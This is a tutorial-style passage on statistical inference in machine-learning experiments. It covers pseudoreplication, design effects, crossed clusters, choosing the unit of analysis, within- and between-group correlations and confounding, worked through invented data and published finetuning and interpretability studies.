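*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows the effect on a p-value with real training runs. The study trained image classifiers on nine combinations of dataset and training condition, such as reduced data or mislabelled examples, with five seeds for each. Ahmadian chose which checkpoint of each run to keep using a validation score that included a penalty for wrong answers, and tested whether a larger penalty led to a better checkpoint, measured by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally. Each run supplied two comparisons between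 a smaller and a larger penalty, one for each method of selecting a checkpoint, for a total of 9 × 5 × 2 = 90 pairs.

A signed-rank test on the 90 pairs gave p = 0.017 for each of two scoring rules, or 0.034 after correction for testing both. Ahmadian reports this only as an illustration of pseudoreplication, and bases the conclusions on a test that uses one average difference per combination and only the eight combinations in the original plan. That test gave p = 0.50 for one scoring rule and 0.125 for the other (0.25 after correction). Adding the ninth combination, so that both tests use the same data, gave p = 0.625 and 0.219. The average differences in macro-F1 were then the same as in the 90-pair analysis, 0.0031 and 0.0029.

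Ahmadian points out that even eight overstates the sample size, because the eight combinations come from only two datasets. But the higher p-values are also weaker evidence against an effect than they look. Five of the eight combinations showed no difference under one scoring rule, and three showed none under the other. A signed-rank test discards such ties, so one test used three differences and the other used five. With five differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so neither test could have reached the 5% level. The t-based confidence intervals are more informative because they use all eight combinations. They also include zero, but they don't rule out a small benefit from the larger penalty.

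Benchmark questions can also be dependent because they come from the same rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) derives 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert-written rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. It reports a mean ICC of 0.896 for a model's answers to questions from one rule. The design effect is therefore about 40 and the effective sample size about 130, barely more than the number of rules. In a comparison of the two best models, a test on the individual questions gave p = 0.15, and a test on the average accuracy per rule gave p = 0.51.

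Other numbers in the same paper suggest a much lower ICC. A design effect of 40 should make confidence intervals about six times wider, a figure De Silva and colleagues describe as a looser bound, but the intervals they calculated from the rules were only 3.2 times wider. Squaring 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, which with 44 questions per rule means an ICC of about 0.2. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules, 0.222, gives roughly the same ICC.

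One possible explanation is that 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's *average* over its 44 questions. Statistical software often reports this as an intraclass correlation (ICC), and it is about 0.9 when the ICC for single questions is 0.2. The design effect requires the ICC for single questions. If so, the benchmark is equivalent to about 500 independent questions rather than 130. The p-value of 0.51 is the same either way, because the test on rule averages doesn't use the ICC.

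### Unequal and crossed clusters

All these formulas assume clusters of equal size. When sizes differ, large clusters matter most, because a cluster of m runs contributes m(m − 1) pairs. *Cluster-Robust Inference* notes that wrongly assuming independence can do much more damage when clusters are large. For an average, the correct replacement for m is Σm_g² / n, where m_g is the number of runs in cluster g.

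Suppose the invented study had 14 runs on rule set A and two on each of the others. The total would still be 24 and the average cluster size 4, but Σm_g² / n would be (196 + 20) / 24 = 9. At an ICC of 0.845, the design effect is then 7.8 and the effective sample size 3.1, which is less than the number of rule sets because rule set A dominates the average. For a slope, the positions of the clusters also matter, because a large cluster at an extreme value of x adds far more to the variance than one near the mean. The Moulton factor also assumes that the true slope is the same in every cluster. If the slope differs between rule sets, the naive standard error can be too small even when ρx is 0.

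Crossed clusters need a term for each way in which two runs can be related. If every run belongs to a rule set with m_A runs and to a base model with m_B runs, the design effect for an average is approximately

1 + (m_A − 1)·ρA + (m_B − 1)·ρB

where ρA and ρB are the shares of variance due to rule sets and to base models. For a slope, each ICC again becomes a product of one for x and one for the errors.

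Leaving out one of the terms can have a large effect. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how far earlier answers in a conversation shift a language model's yes-or-no verdicts, using 12 models and 63 test items. The 8,387 scores had an ICC of 0.066 for items and 0.026 for models. Temkit put only the larger ICC into the formula, with an average of 133 scores per item, and got an effective sample size of about 870.

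But each model has about 699 scores, so the smaller ICC applies to much larger clusters. The term for items is 132 × 0.066 = 8.7, and the term for models is 698 × 0.026 = 18.1. Together they give a design effect of about 28 and an effective sample size of about 300. With that sample size, the average shift that Temkit found, 0.17 standard deviations, would still be about three standard errors from zero, compared with almost 16 if every score is treated as independent. The term for models is needed only if the claim is about language models in general rather than these 12.

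## Choosing the unit of analysis from the claim

One set of runs can support a claim about 12 particular language models without supporting a claim about language models in general. The correct sample size therefore depends on what the study claims. The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one observation in the test, such as a run, a rule set or a base model.

### From a sentence to a unit

An analyst can get from the claim to the unit in four steps:

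1. Write the claim as a sentence, for example "Rule sets that a probe reads more easily in the base model change behaviour more after finetuning."
2. Name the population that the sentence covers beyond the runs in the study. It may be new finetuning seeds, new rule sets, new base models, or several of these.
3. Find the level at which the predictor varies, or at which the researchers assigned it. A probe score taken before finetuning varies between rule sets, while a learning rate may vary from run to run.
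4. Test at the highest level that step 2 or step 3 requires, where a rule set is higher than the runs trained on it. If the design crosses rule sets with base models, neither is higher, and a claim may require both.

In the invented dataset of 24 runs, the claim is about rule sets and the probe score varies only between rule sets, so there are six units. Narrowing the claim to new seeds on the same six rule sets would still leave six units, because extra seeds add no new probe scores.

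The predictor alone can require a higher-level unit of analysis. For example, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point in a text. He measured how strongly heads attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia models, with nine pretraining seeds each. In regressions with a random term for the seed, larger models developed this behaviour earlier and reached a higher peak (p < 0.001 for both).

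Model size takes only four values in these data, so the p-values apply to a claim about new seeds of these four models. A claim about the effect of size in general has only four units, and the textbook two-sided p-value for a correlation is then exactly 1 − |r|. To be significant at the 5% level, |r| would have to exceed 0.95.

### Fixed and random factors

Step 2 is to decide whether each factor is fixed or random. A factor is *fixed* if the claim concerns only the levels in the study, and *random* if those levels represent a larger population. The base model is fixed in a claim about Llama 3.1 8B and random in a claim about open language models. Differences between the levels of a random factor add to the uncertainty of the result, because another study would have used other levels.

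Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* made the distinction well known. Psychologists of language often had a group of people respond to a list of words, tested the results with people as the random factor, and drew conclusions about the whole language. Suppose such a study compares twenty nouns with twenty verbs, and the nouns happen to be easier. Nearly every participant responds faster to the nouns. Adding participants makes the difference more significant, but another list of words might reverse it.

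Clark argued that the words should be a random factor too. He recommended a statistic that combines F₁, the test with people as units, and F₂, the test with words as units:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

The result is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. For example, if F₁ is 16 and F₂ is 4, min F′ is 3.2. Analysts now usually fit a mixed model with crossed random effects instead. In a finetuning study, the rule sets correspond to the word list and the seeds to the participants.

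Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. He treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population and the model as fixed. If a model answers each question several times, he advises computing the standard error from the average score on each question. He also clusters related questions, such as translations of the same question in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error of the MGSM score was 1.62 percentage points when versions were clustered by original question, compared with 0.86 when all 2,500 were treated as independent.

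Treating rule sets or base models as random assumes that others could have been used instead, even though researchers don't draw them at random from all possible ones. The p-value applies only to others that researchers would have collected in a similar way. The assumption is weakest for base models. As Trott notes, the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models.

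### The dispute over when to cluster

Statisticians disagree about which groupings an analysis needs to account for. The traditional view is that the analyst should account for any group whose members share something that could make their errors alike. A 2015 survey by Cameron and Miller described a consensus in favour of large, aggregated clusters, up to the point where there are too few of them. For finetuning, this would mean accounting for every grouping that could contribute variance, including base models, rule sets and reused seed numbers.

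*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023) argues that the study's design should determine whether to cluster. The relevant questions are whether the researchers sampled clusters first, so that the population contains clusters absent from the data, and whether they assigned the treatment by cluster or in a way that is correlated within clusters. If the answer to both is no, the analyst should not cluster, even if clustering would change the standard error. The paper objects to using correlated errors as the reason to cluster, because that argument could justify almost any grouping. In a regression of wages on education, for instance, it supports clustering by age group as readily as by state.

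Their main example is a simulated population of ten million units in 100 clusters. A coin flip decides whether each unit receives a treatment. The treatment raises the outcome by one in half of the clusters and lowers it by one in the other half, so the average effect is zero. Each sample is a random 1% of all units, so it includes all 100 clusters. The clustered standard error is 0.100, as expected from 100 cluster effects with a standard deviation of one. The correct standard error is the unclustered one, which is less than a tenth as large. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the unclustered confidence intervals were accurate, while the clustered intervals were much too wide.

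The Moulton factor would not show the gap between the two standard errors, because the effect differs from cluster to cluster. The treatment and the residuals each have a within-cluster correlation of 0.001, but the product of treatment and residual has a within-cluster correlation of 0.5.

Suppose the 100 clusters are rule sets. If the claim is about these 100, the small standard error is right, because a repeat of the study would use the same rule sets. If they represent thousands of others, the clustered standard error is right, because another hundred could easily have an average effect of 0.1 or −0.1. Abadie and colleagues agree that the usual clustering adjustment is appropriate when a study observes only a few clusters from a large population. Much of the dispute is therefore about which population the analyst names in step 2.

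For a typical correlation study, both sides would cluster by rule set, because the rule sets are a small selection from many possible ones and all runs on a rule set have the same or similar values of the predictor. The two sides disagree when researchers randomize something for each run, such as a high or low learning rate, and limit the claim to the rule sets they used. The design-based argument is stronger here, because randomizing each run provides the independence that the test needs, and clustering could hide a real effect.

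Researchers observe an internal measure, such as a probe score, rather than assign it. A rule set may affect the probe scores of all runs trained on it in the same way. Without randomization, it is hard to justify leaving out a plausible grouping, even if including it reduces precision somewhat.

### A crossed example with 120 runs

Suppose researchers finetune four base models on each of ten rule sets, with three seeds per combination, for 120 runs. The predictor is a probe score measured before finetuning, one for each pair of base model and rule set, so it has 40 values. Its correlation with behaviour is r = 0.45. The table shows what the textbook formula gives when r stays at 0.45 and only the number of units changes.

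| Unit | n | t | p | Claim that the unit fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 120 | 5.47 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Runs that are no more alike when they share a base model or rule set |
| Combination of base model and rule set | 40 | 3.11 | 0.004 | New combinations, if sharing only a base model or only a rule set does not make errors alike |
| Rule set | 10 | 1.43 | 0.19 | New rule sets, on these four base models |
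| Base model | 4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | New base models, with these ten rule sets |

The row for 120 runs does not support a claim about new seeds, because all three seeds in a combination share one probe score and comparing them reveals nothing about the effect of that score. The row for 40 combinations removes the repeated seeds but still treats the errors of two rule sets tested on one base model as unrelated. A claim about both new rule sets and new base models requires a single analysis that includes both kinds of variation, which neither of the last two rows provides.

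The table isolates the effect of n, but an analyst can't simply put a smaller n into the formula, because r changes when the data are averages. If x is the same for all runs in a unit,

r between runs = r between averages × √(share of the variance in y that lies between units)

Averaging removes the seed noise from y but doesn't change x, so the correlation moves further from zero. If seeds caused 30% of the variance in behaviour, the 40 averages would correlate with x at 0.45 / √0.7 = 0.54, and the p-value would be about 0.0003 instead of 0.004.

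Averaging over base models as well can raise or lower r, because x then changes too. The 120 runs might correlate at 0.45, the ten rule-set averages at 0.7 and the four base-model averages at −0.2, so the overall r would describe neither relation between averages. The p-values would be 0.02 for a claim about new rule sets and 0.80 for a claim about new base models.

### Averaging to the unit

For the dataset of 24 runs, averaging leaves one point per rule set. The x values are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the average scores are −2, 1, −4, 3, −1 and 3. The sums are Sxx = 70, Syy = 40 and Sxy = 26, which give

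r = 26 / √(70 × 40) = 0.49

The slope is still 26 / 70 = 0.371. The squared residuals sum to 30.3, and dividing by 4 degrees of freedom gives an error variance of 7.59. The standard error is √(7.59 / 70) = 0.329, so t = 1.13 on 4 degrees of freedom and p = 0.32, compared with p = 0.024 in the naive analysis.

Averaging gives the same standard error and t as the design effect, but doesn't require an estimate of the ICC. The two methods agree because every rule set has four runs and one value of x, so averaging loses no information about the slope. The correlation rises only slightly, from 0.458 to 0.49, because 87% of the variance in y lies between rule sets. The higher figure describes how well x predicts the average for a rule set, so it overstates how well x predicts a single run.

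In other designs, averaging can lose information. If the researchers had probed each finetuned model, the four runs on a rule set would each have their own value of x, and averaging would discard any relation among them. That relation may be the point of the study, for example if the question is whether a probe can tell which of several finetuned models has learned a bad habit.

Averaging also gives every rule set equal weight, however many runs it has. This matters little when the ICC is high. With the variances estimated for the 24 runs, 7.25 between rule sets and 1.33 within them, an average of two runs would have an error variance of 7.9 and an average of fourteen would have 7.3. If the variances were 0.5 between and 8 within, the error variances would be 4.5 and 1.1, and the analyst should give more weight to the rule set with more runs.

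Plotting only the averages hides how much results vary between seeds. If half the runs on a rule set learn the behaviour completely and the other half don't learn it at all, the average can be the same as if every run had learned it partly. Researchers can show this variation by plotting the individual runs faintly behind the averages they test.

### Seventy relations in each of eleven models

Mehri and Schütze claim that the more readable a relation is in a pretrained model, the better new knowledge built on it generalizes. The claim covers new relations, and the probe score varies between relations within a model, so the four steps lead to the relation as the unit, with 70 units per model. Mehri and Schütze used this unit in their analysis. They calculated a separate correlation for each of the eleven models, then repeatedly resampled the 70 relations with replacement and recomputed the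 correlation to get confidence intervals. No 95% interval extended below 0.72.

The repeated runs do not count toward the sample size. The main results use only the first run for each relation, and the average of three runs is a check. For the model with repeats on all 70 relations, the three runs gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, and the three-run averages gave a correlation of 0.93. Averaging hardly raised the correlation, so the seeds and the random labels added little noise.

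The relations are not fully independent, because six of them cover attributes of the same pool of 300 towns, such as latitude, elevation and population. Counting the six as one cluster would leave 65 units, too small a change to matter. Even the lowest of the eleven correlations, 0.87, would be significant with only six independent relations, for which the threshold is 0.811. Dependence among relations could make the intervals somewhat too narrow, but it can't plausibly explain the correlation.

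The eleven correlations all use the same relations, so they are not eleven separate confirmations. In a further check on ten models and 17 relations, the 95% intervals for single models extended between 0.06 and 0.21 from the estimate, about 0.15 on average. The interval for the mean of the ten correlations extended 0.13, whereas ten independent studies would have reduced it to about 0.05. Mehri and Schütze obtained the correct figure of 0.13 by applying each resample of the relations to all ten models.

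For a claim about new base models, each model contributes one correlation. Two of the eleven models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so there are at most ten separate base models, all with strong positive correlations. If the sign were a coin toss for each model, ten matching signs would have a probability of 0.002. This is good evidence that the correlation holds in other open models of similar size, at least for these 70 relations. It is weaker evidence for much larger models, since the largest in the study has 27 billion parameters.

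### 274 teachers and one recipient

Yang and Park also repeated their transfer of fifth-layer activations, a form of distillation, with 274 of their 278 models as teachers and one poor model as the recipient. Every teacher raised the recipient's generalization score, from 0.07 without a teacher to as high as 0.32 with the best. Across the 274 teachers, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score.

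The predictor varies between teachers, and each teacher comes from its own pretraining run, so 274 is the right sample size for a claim about new teachers of the same kind. The shared recipient doesn't invalidate the p-value for this claim. If the recipient is unusually easy to improve, all 274 scores rise by the same amount and the correlation stays the same.

But the data include only one recipient. Another recipient might benefit much less from a good teacher, which would change the slope, and adding more teachers can't show how much the slope varies between recipients. The correlation of 0.70 has therefore been shown only for this recipient.

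Yang and Park also ran smaller experiments with other recipients. They distilled 29 teachers into each of three poor models and ranked the teachers for each recipient. The rank correlations between recipients were 0.43 to 0.61, so good teachers tended to be good for all three, but the rankings still differed considerably, which may be due to the recipients or to noise in single runs. They also distilled one good teacher into eight recipients. Seven improved from scores of 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35, and the eighth reached 0.20. This supports the claim that distillation helps other recipients, with eight units. Apart from the 274 runs, the evidence that *better* teachers help *more* comes from only three recipients.

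The sentence also has to name the predictor precisely. The main correlation uses teacher scores from finetuning with an added penalty on changes to the model's activations. In the experiment with 29 teachers, scores from ordinary finetuning did not predict the benefit to the recipients (r = −0.21).

### When one base model is enough

A claim about one base model doesn't need to be tested on a second one. A company that wants to know whether a probe predicts bad behaviour after finetuning its own deployed model has no reason to test someone else's. Everything the runs inherit from the base model is part of what the claim describes. Trott accepts that generalization is no concern for a study meant to describe an individual model, though he argues that interpretability researchers mostly look for mechanisms that recur across models.

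The objection only works if the claim stays that narrow. A paper commits Clark's fallacy if it tests one base model and concludes that "language models" have some property, because it treats the base model as fixed in the analysis but random in the conclusion.

A model's name can refer to one particular file of weights or to a recipe of architecture, data and training that would produce different weights with another seed. Yang and Park's models all followed one recipe but generalized very differently. Trott found that attention to the preceding token emerged at about the same point in pretraining for every seed, roughly step 1,000 of 143,000. The layer where it was strongest was less consistent, and in the smallest model it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A single pretraining run could have supported a correct claim about the timing for the whole recipe, but a claim about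 the layer might have been true only of that run.

Limiting the claim to one base model also doesn't change the unit of analysis. All 24 runs in the invented dataset start from the same base model, but a claim about new rule sets for that model still rests on six observations.

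## When the shared rule set produces the correlation

Testing at the right unit gives a sound p-value for whether two measures correlate across new rule sets, but it doesn't show why they correlate. Any property of a rule set could be a *confounder*, a common cause of both measures. Suppose difficult rules lower both the probe score and the behavioural score after finetuning. If each score correlates with difficulty at −0.7 and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49.

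The six averages in the invented dataset also correlate at 0.49, with a p-value of 0.32. With 100 rule sets, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The correlation would indeed be nonzero, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the probe had found something that drives behaviour. Correcting the standard error fixes the margin of error around the estimate, but neither that correction nor more data removes the bias that confounding adds to the estimate itself.

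### Between rule sets and within them

In the 24 runs, the four runs on each rule set share one probe score, so the scores can only correlate between rule sets. Suppose the researchers instead probe each finetuned model, and the behavioural scores and each rule set's average probe score stay the same. The probe score x now varies among runs on the same rule set.

| Rule set | x of the four runs | y of the four runs |
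|---|---|---|
| A | −7, −5, −5, −3 | −1, −1, −3, −3 |
| B | −5, −3, −3, −1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| C | −3, −1, −1, 1 | −3, −3, −5, −5 |
| D | −1, 1, 1, 3 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| E | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 0, 0, −2, −2 |
| F | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |

The *between-group correlation* uses each rule set's average x and y. For the *within-group correlation*, the analyst subtracts the rule set's averages from each run's x and y (demeaning) and correlates the deviations. The sums for the two parts add up to the sums for all 24 runs.

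| Part | Sxx | Syy | Sxy | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between rule sets | 280 | 160 | 104 | 0.49 |
| Within rule sets | 48 | 24 | −24 | −0.71 |
| All 24 runs | 328 | 184 | 80 | 0.33 |

Rule sets with higher probe scores tend to have higher behavioural scores, but among runs on the same rule set, those with higher probe scores tend to have lower behavioural scores. This is Simpson's paradox, in which the direction of an association in a population reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that the paradox is most likely when researchers use data at one level to draw conclusions about another, such as when they compare groups to draw conclusions about individuals.

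The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the other two:

r = r_between · √(Bx · By) + r_within · √((1 − Bx)(1 − By))

Bx and By are the shares of Sxx and Syy that lie between rule sets, here 0.854 and 0.870. The formula gives 0.491 × 0.862 − 0.707 × 0.138 = 0.33. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) gives the version for a whole population, in which the ICCs of x and y replace the two shares. When both ICCs are high, a correlation across all runs is mostly a correlation between rule sets, even if the scatterplot shows hundreds of points.

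*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes the within-group correlation as the fit of parallel lines, one per group. In its invented example of ten people measured five times each, the within-person correlation is 0.96 and the correlation between the ten people's averages is 0.13. The degrees of freedom are the number of observations minus the number of groups minus one. For the 24 runs, that is 24 − 6 − 1 = 17, which gives t = −4.12 and p = 0.0007.

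Demeaning removes the effect of anything shared by all runs on a rule set, such as the difficulty of the rule or the wording of the documents, even if nobody has measured it, but not the effect of things that vary from run to run, such as a learning rate that affects both scores. Demeaning also requires x to vary within rule sets. If the probe score comes from a single base model before finetuning, all runs on a rule set have the same score, so there is no within-group correlation to compute. Researchers can restore some variation by finetuning several base models on each rule set, because each base model gives its own probe score.

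### Eighty hidden decision trees

Correcting for clustering would not have helped Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so they can test whether interpretability tools reveal it. Wang and colleagues suspected that this training often damages a model's general abilities, and that the damage affects how well the tools work.

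They examined 80 of the car-buying models that Zhong and colleagues had trained for Pando. Each model was trained on its own decision tree, so the analysis has 80 units. There were 20 trees at each depth from one to four, where depth is the number of attributes the tree tests before giving an answer.

For each model and tool, a language model received ten cars, the finetuned model's yes-or-no answers and the tool's output, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model applied that rule to 90 other cars, and the share of correct predictions was the tool's recovery accuracy. Two of the nine "tools" were baselines with no information from inside the model. In the *sample-only* baseline, the language model received only the ten cars and the answers. The other baseline predicted each answer from the most similar of the ten cars, without a language model.

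To measure general ability, Wang and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat responses. They subtracted from each score the average for its tree depth, then computed Spearman's ρ, the correlation between ranks. (This is not the ρ in the design effect, which stands for the ICC.) Both ability scores correlated positively with recovery accuracy for all eight agents that used a language model, with ρ between 0.26 and 0.42. With 80 models, a correlation above about 0.22 is significant at the 5% level.

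The sample-only baseline had the same correlation, although it never examined the model, so these results do not establish that more capable models are easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues had kept only test cars on which the finetuned model followed its rule. A more capable model with the same rule would therefore have supplied practically the same ten examples, and its ability could not have affected the baseline's result. In a regression on four measures of the model's quality, the sample-only baseline had the largest MT-Bench coefficient of all nine tools.

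Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the rules. Zhong and colleagues had randomly assigned the answers at the ends of the branches, within limits on the overall balance, so some tests in a tree don't affect the outcome. One tree of depth three reduces to a single question, whether the car is used, and all nine tools recovered it perfectly. Another tree of the same depth depends on brand, number of seats and price, and average recovery accuracy was 0.63.

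As a measure of this effective complexity, they calculated how accurately the best rule with only one attribute could reproduce each tree's answers.

| Tree depth | Average accuracy of the best one-attribute rule | Trees it reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0 of 20 |

Among trees of the same depth, this accuracy correlated at 0.46 to 0.78 with the recovery accuracy of the nine tools, at 0.36 with MMLU and at 0.34 with MT-Bench. A simple rule is easier to infer from examples, and learning it damages the model less.

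They then partialled out the accuracy of the one-attribute rule. *Partialling* removes from both measures whatever a third variable predicts, and correlates what is left:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation that the third variable would produce alone. For MT-Bench and the sample-only baseline, the third variable would produce about 0.34 × 0.76 = 0.26. After partialling out the third variable, all the correlations between ability and recovery moved close to zero, and none was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

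An expected correlation of 0.26 is at the bottom of the observed range, so this variable may not fully account for the observed correlations. It is also a rough measure of complexity, since two trees can differ in complexity even if a single attribute approximates them equally well. Partialling removes only the part of a confounder that the analyst has measured. The sample-only result is stronger evidence against a causal effect of ability because it doesn't depend on how complexity is measured.

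### What makes a good negative control

The sample-only baseline served as a *negative control*, a comparison in which the proposed cause can't have an effect but the suspected confounder can. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, requires that the control have no causal link to the variable of interest but be subject to the same confounding. It also advises researchers to specify the source and expected direction of the bias in advance.

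The nearest-neighbour baseline meets the first requirement as well as the sample-only baseline does, but it would not have revealed the problem. In the regression, the four quality measures explained only 3% of the variance in its accuracy beyond tree depth (p = 0.52). Its accuracy correlates less strongly with rule complexity than the sample-only baseline's does (0.46 instead of 0.76). The confounder should therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.46 × 0.36 = 0.17 with MMLU, which is too small to detect reliably in 80 models.

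A control that shows no correlation is thus reassuring only if it responds strongly to the suspected confounder. *Negative controls*, a paper on the concepts and caveats of the method, warns that a control can also show no correlation because two opposing biases cancel. It adds that a correlation in the control may come from something other than confounding, such as measurement error.

### Comparing two models with the same rule

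Wang and colleagues also compared models that had learned the same rule through different training methods. Zhong and colleagues had used supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues trained a second model on each of the 80 rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The two models in each pair started from the same base model, and both followed their rule in at least 95% of validation examples.

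*Differencing* subtracts the scores of one model from those of the other. Let α be the combined effect of everything about a rule that makes it easier or harder to recover, and c the average effect of changing the training method:

y₁ = α + β·x₁ + e₁

y₂ = α + c + β·x₂ + e₂

y₂ − y₁ = c + β·(x₂ − x₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The rule's effect α cancels, even if no one has measured it. With two models per rule, this is equivalent to demeaning by rule.

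Wang and colleagues regressed the change in each tool's recovery accuracy on the changes in four quality scores (MMLU, MT-Bench, and the naturalness of the model's written reasoning and of its activations), with a separate intercept for each tree depth. For the logit lens, the four changes explained 25% of the variance beyond tree depth (p = 0.0002). The standardized coefficients for MMLU and MT-Bench were both 0.34, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The p-value stayed at or below 0.05 whichever single rule they left out. Circuit tracing, which maps how parts of the network influence the output, also gave a significant result (p = 0.008), but leaving out one rule could raise its p-value to 0.23.

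No correlation between an individual change in quality and an individual change in recovery remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is compatible with the regression result, because the regression tests four scores together, while the separate correlations are corrected for 36 tests. The data therefore support a link between the logit lens and the set of quality scores, but they don't identify one score as responsible.

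Differencing removes a property of the rule only if that property has the same effect under both training methods. If complexity affects an SFT model more than a DPO model, α does not cancel. This seems likely for general ability, because on MT-Bench the SFT models scored 10.4% below the base model at depth one and 20.4% below at depth four, while the DPO models scored 4.8% and 7.8% below. The separate intercepts absorb the average difference between depths, but trees of the same depth also vary in complexity.

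The DPO training settings also varied with the rule. The default settings were enough for all 20 trees of depth one, but for only seven of the 20 at depth four. Wang and colleagues trained the models that fell short more aggressively, in some cases with a learning rate ten times as high. A higher learning rate could change both general ability and what the logit lens shows. It would be useful to repeat the regression on the 63 rules for which the default settings were enough, adding the accuracy of the one-attribute rule as a predictor.

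The sample-only baseline showed no association between changes (p = 0.95), but this can't rule out either problem. The baseline doesn't use the model itself, so complexity affects its accuracy almost equally before and after retraining, and the effect cancels in the change in accuracy. This would happen even if complexity strongly affected the *change* in the logit lens.

Differencing also adds noise. If the errors of the two measurements are independent and equally large, their difference has twice the error variance, while the real differences between two models with the same rule may be small. Recovery accuracy is already noisy. When Wang and colleagues ran one tool five times on the same model of depth three, its accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. They reduced this noise by dropping the highest and lowest of five runs and averaging the rest. The correlation between changes may therefore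 be weak even when there is a real effect.

### Nineteen models in three families

Wang and colleagues found a similar association in another suite, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used up to seven training recipes per quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

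The quirks differ in how often the models show them and how easily tools find them. Families that show their quirk more often also appear easier to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues warn that the nature of the quirk confounds this association, and it rests on only three points, one per family. They suggest training each family at several levels of quirk expression to allow comparison within families.

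Wang and colleagues analysed 19 of these models, seven for baking, seven for Italian food and five for submarines. They subtracted each family's average from its models' scores before computing correlations. Scores from applying the logit lens directly to the finetuned model correlated with MMLU at ρ = 0.76, with MT-Bench at 0.61 and with the naturalness of the model's written reasoning at 0.58.

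The textbook formula for 19 points uses 17 degrees of freedom, which is too many here. Deviations from a family average must sum to zero, so seven models supply only six free deviations. The three families supply 6 + 6 + 4 = 16, and estimating the slope uses one more, which leaves 15. The t-formula is only an approximation for ρ, but it shows the size of the difference:

t = 0.58 × √(15 / (1 − 0.58²)) = 2.76

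| Score | ρ | p with 17 degrees of freedom | p with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.76 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| MT-Bench | 0.61 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 0.58 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

All three correlations remained significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for 16 tests. With the p-values in the last column, only the correlation with MMLU would. They also applied the logit lens to the difference between each finetuned model's activations and those of its base model, and the result had almost no correlation with MMLU (0.16) or MT-Bench (0.01).

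Subtracting family averages does not remove the similarity between models trained with the same recipe, and the same recipes recur in all three families. Supervised finetuning on chat transcripts mixed with unrelated data gave MT-Bench scores of 3.85, 3.79 and 4.15 in the three families. DPO without unrelated data gave 5.30, 5.19 and 5.24. The 19 models are therefore not independent even after the subtraction, and 15 degrees of freedom is still too many.

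The recipe may also explain the correlation. After adjustment for family, the probability that a randomly chosen DPO model scored higher than a randomly chosen SFT model was 0.90 on MMLU, 0.88 on MT-Bench, and 0.96 on the logit lens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the split between DPO and SFT accounts for most of the correlation.

An analyst could subtract the effects of both family and recipe. That would leave 19 − 3 − 6 − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be significant. Subtracting the recipe's effect is appropriate if DPO makes the logit lens more informative for reasons unrelated to general ability, because the recipe is then a confounder. But if DPO preserves general ability and this in turn makes the logit lens more informative, the subtraction would remove much of the real relationship between general ability and the lens's informativeness.

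Controlling for a variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*). The change doesn't show whether the adjusted or unadjusted correlation answers the causal question. For these 19 models, an experiment that varied general ability but kept the recipe fixed would be more informative than another adjustment.

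### Checking a correlation for a shared cause

1. **Plot the runs by group.** Give each rule set its own colour and fitted line, and mark its average. The plot shows whether the relation lies between groups, within them or both, and whether the slopes agree. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted one of three demographic biases in each of 163 medical models. MT-Bench scores correlated with how much a variant of the logit lens revealed about the bias at +0.29 for race, −0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age. A single within-group correlation for all three would hide this disagreement.

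2. **Report both correlations.** Give the between-group correlation with the number of groups, and the within-group correlation with its reduced degrees of freedom. If x doesn't vary within groups, report that the within-group correlation can't be computed. When groups recur in a crossed design, as the recipes do, repeat the comparison for the second grouping.

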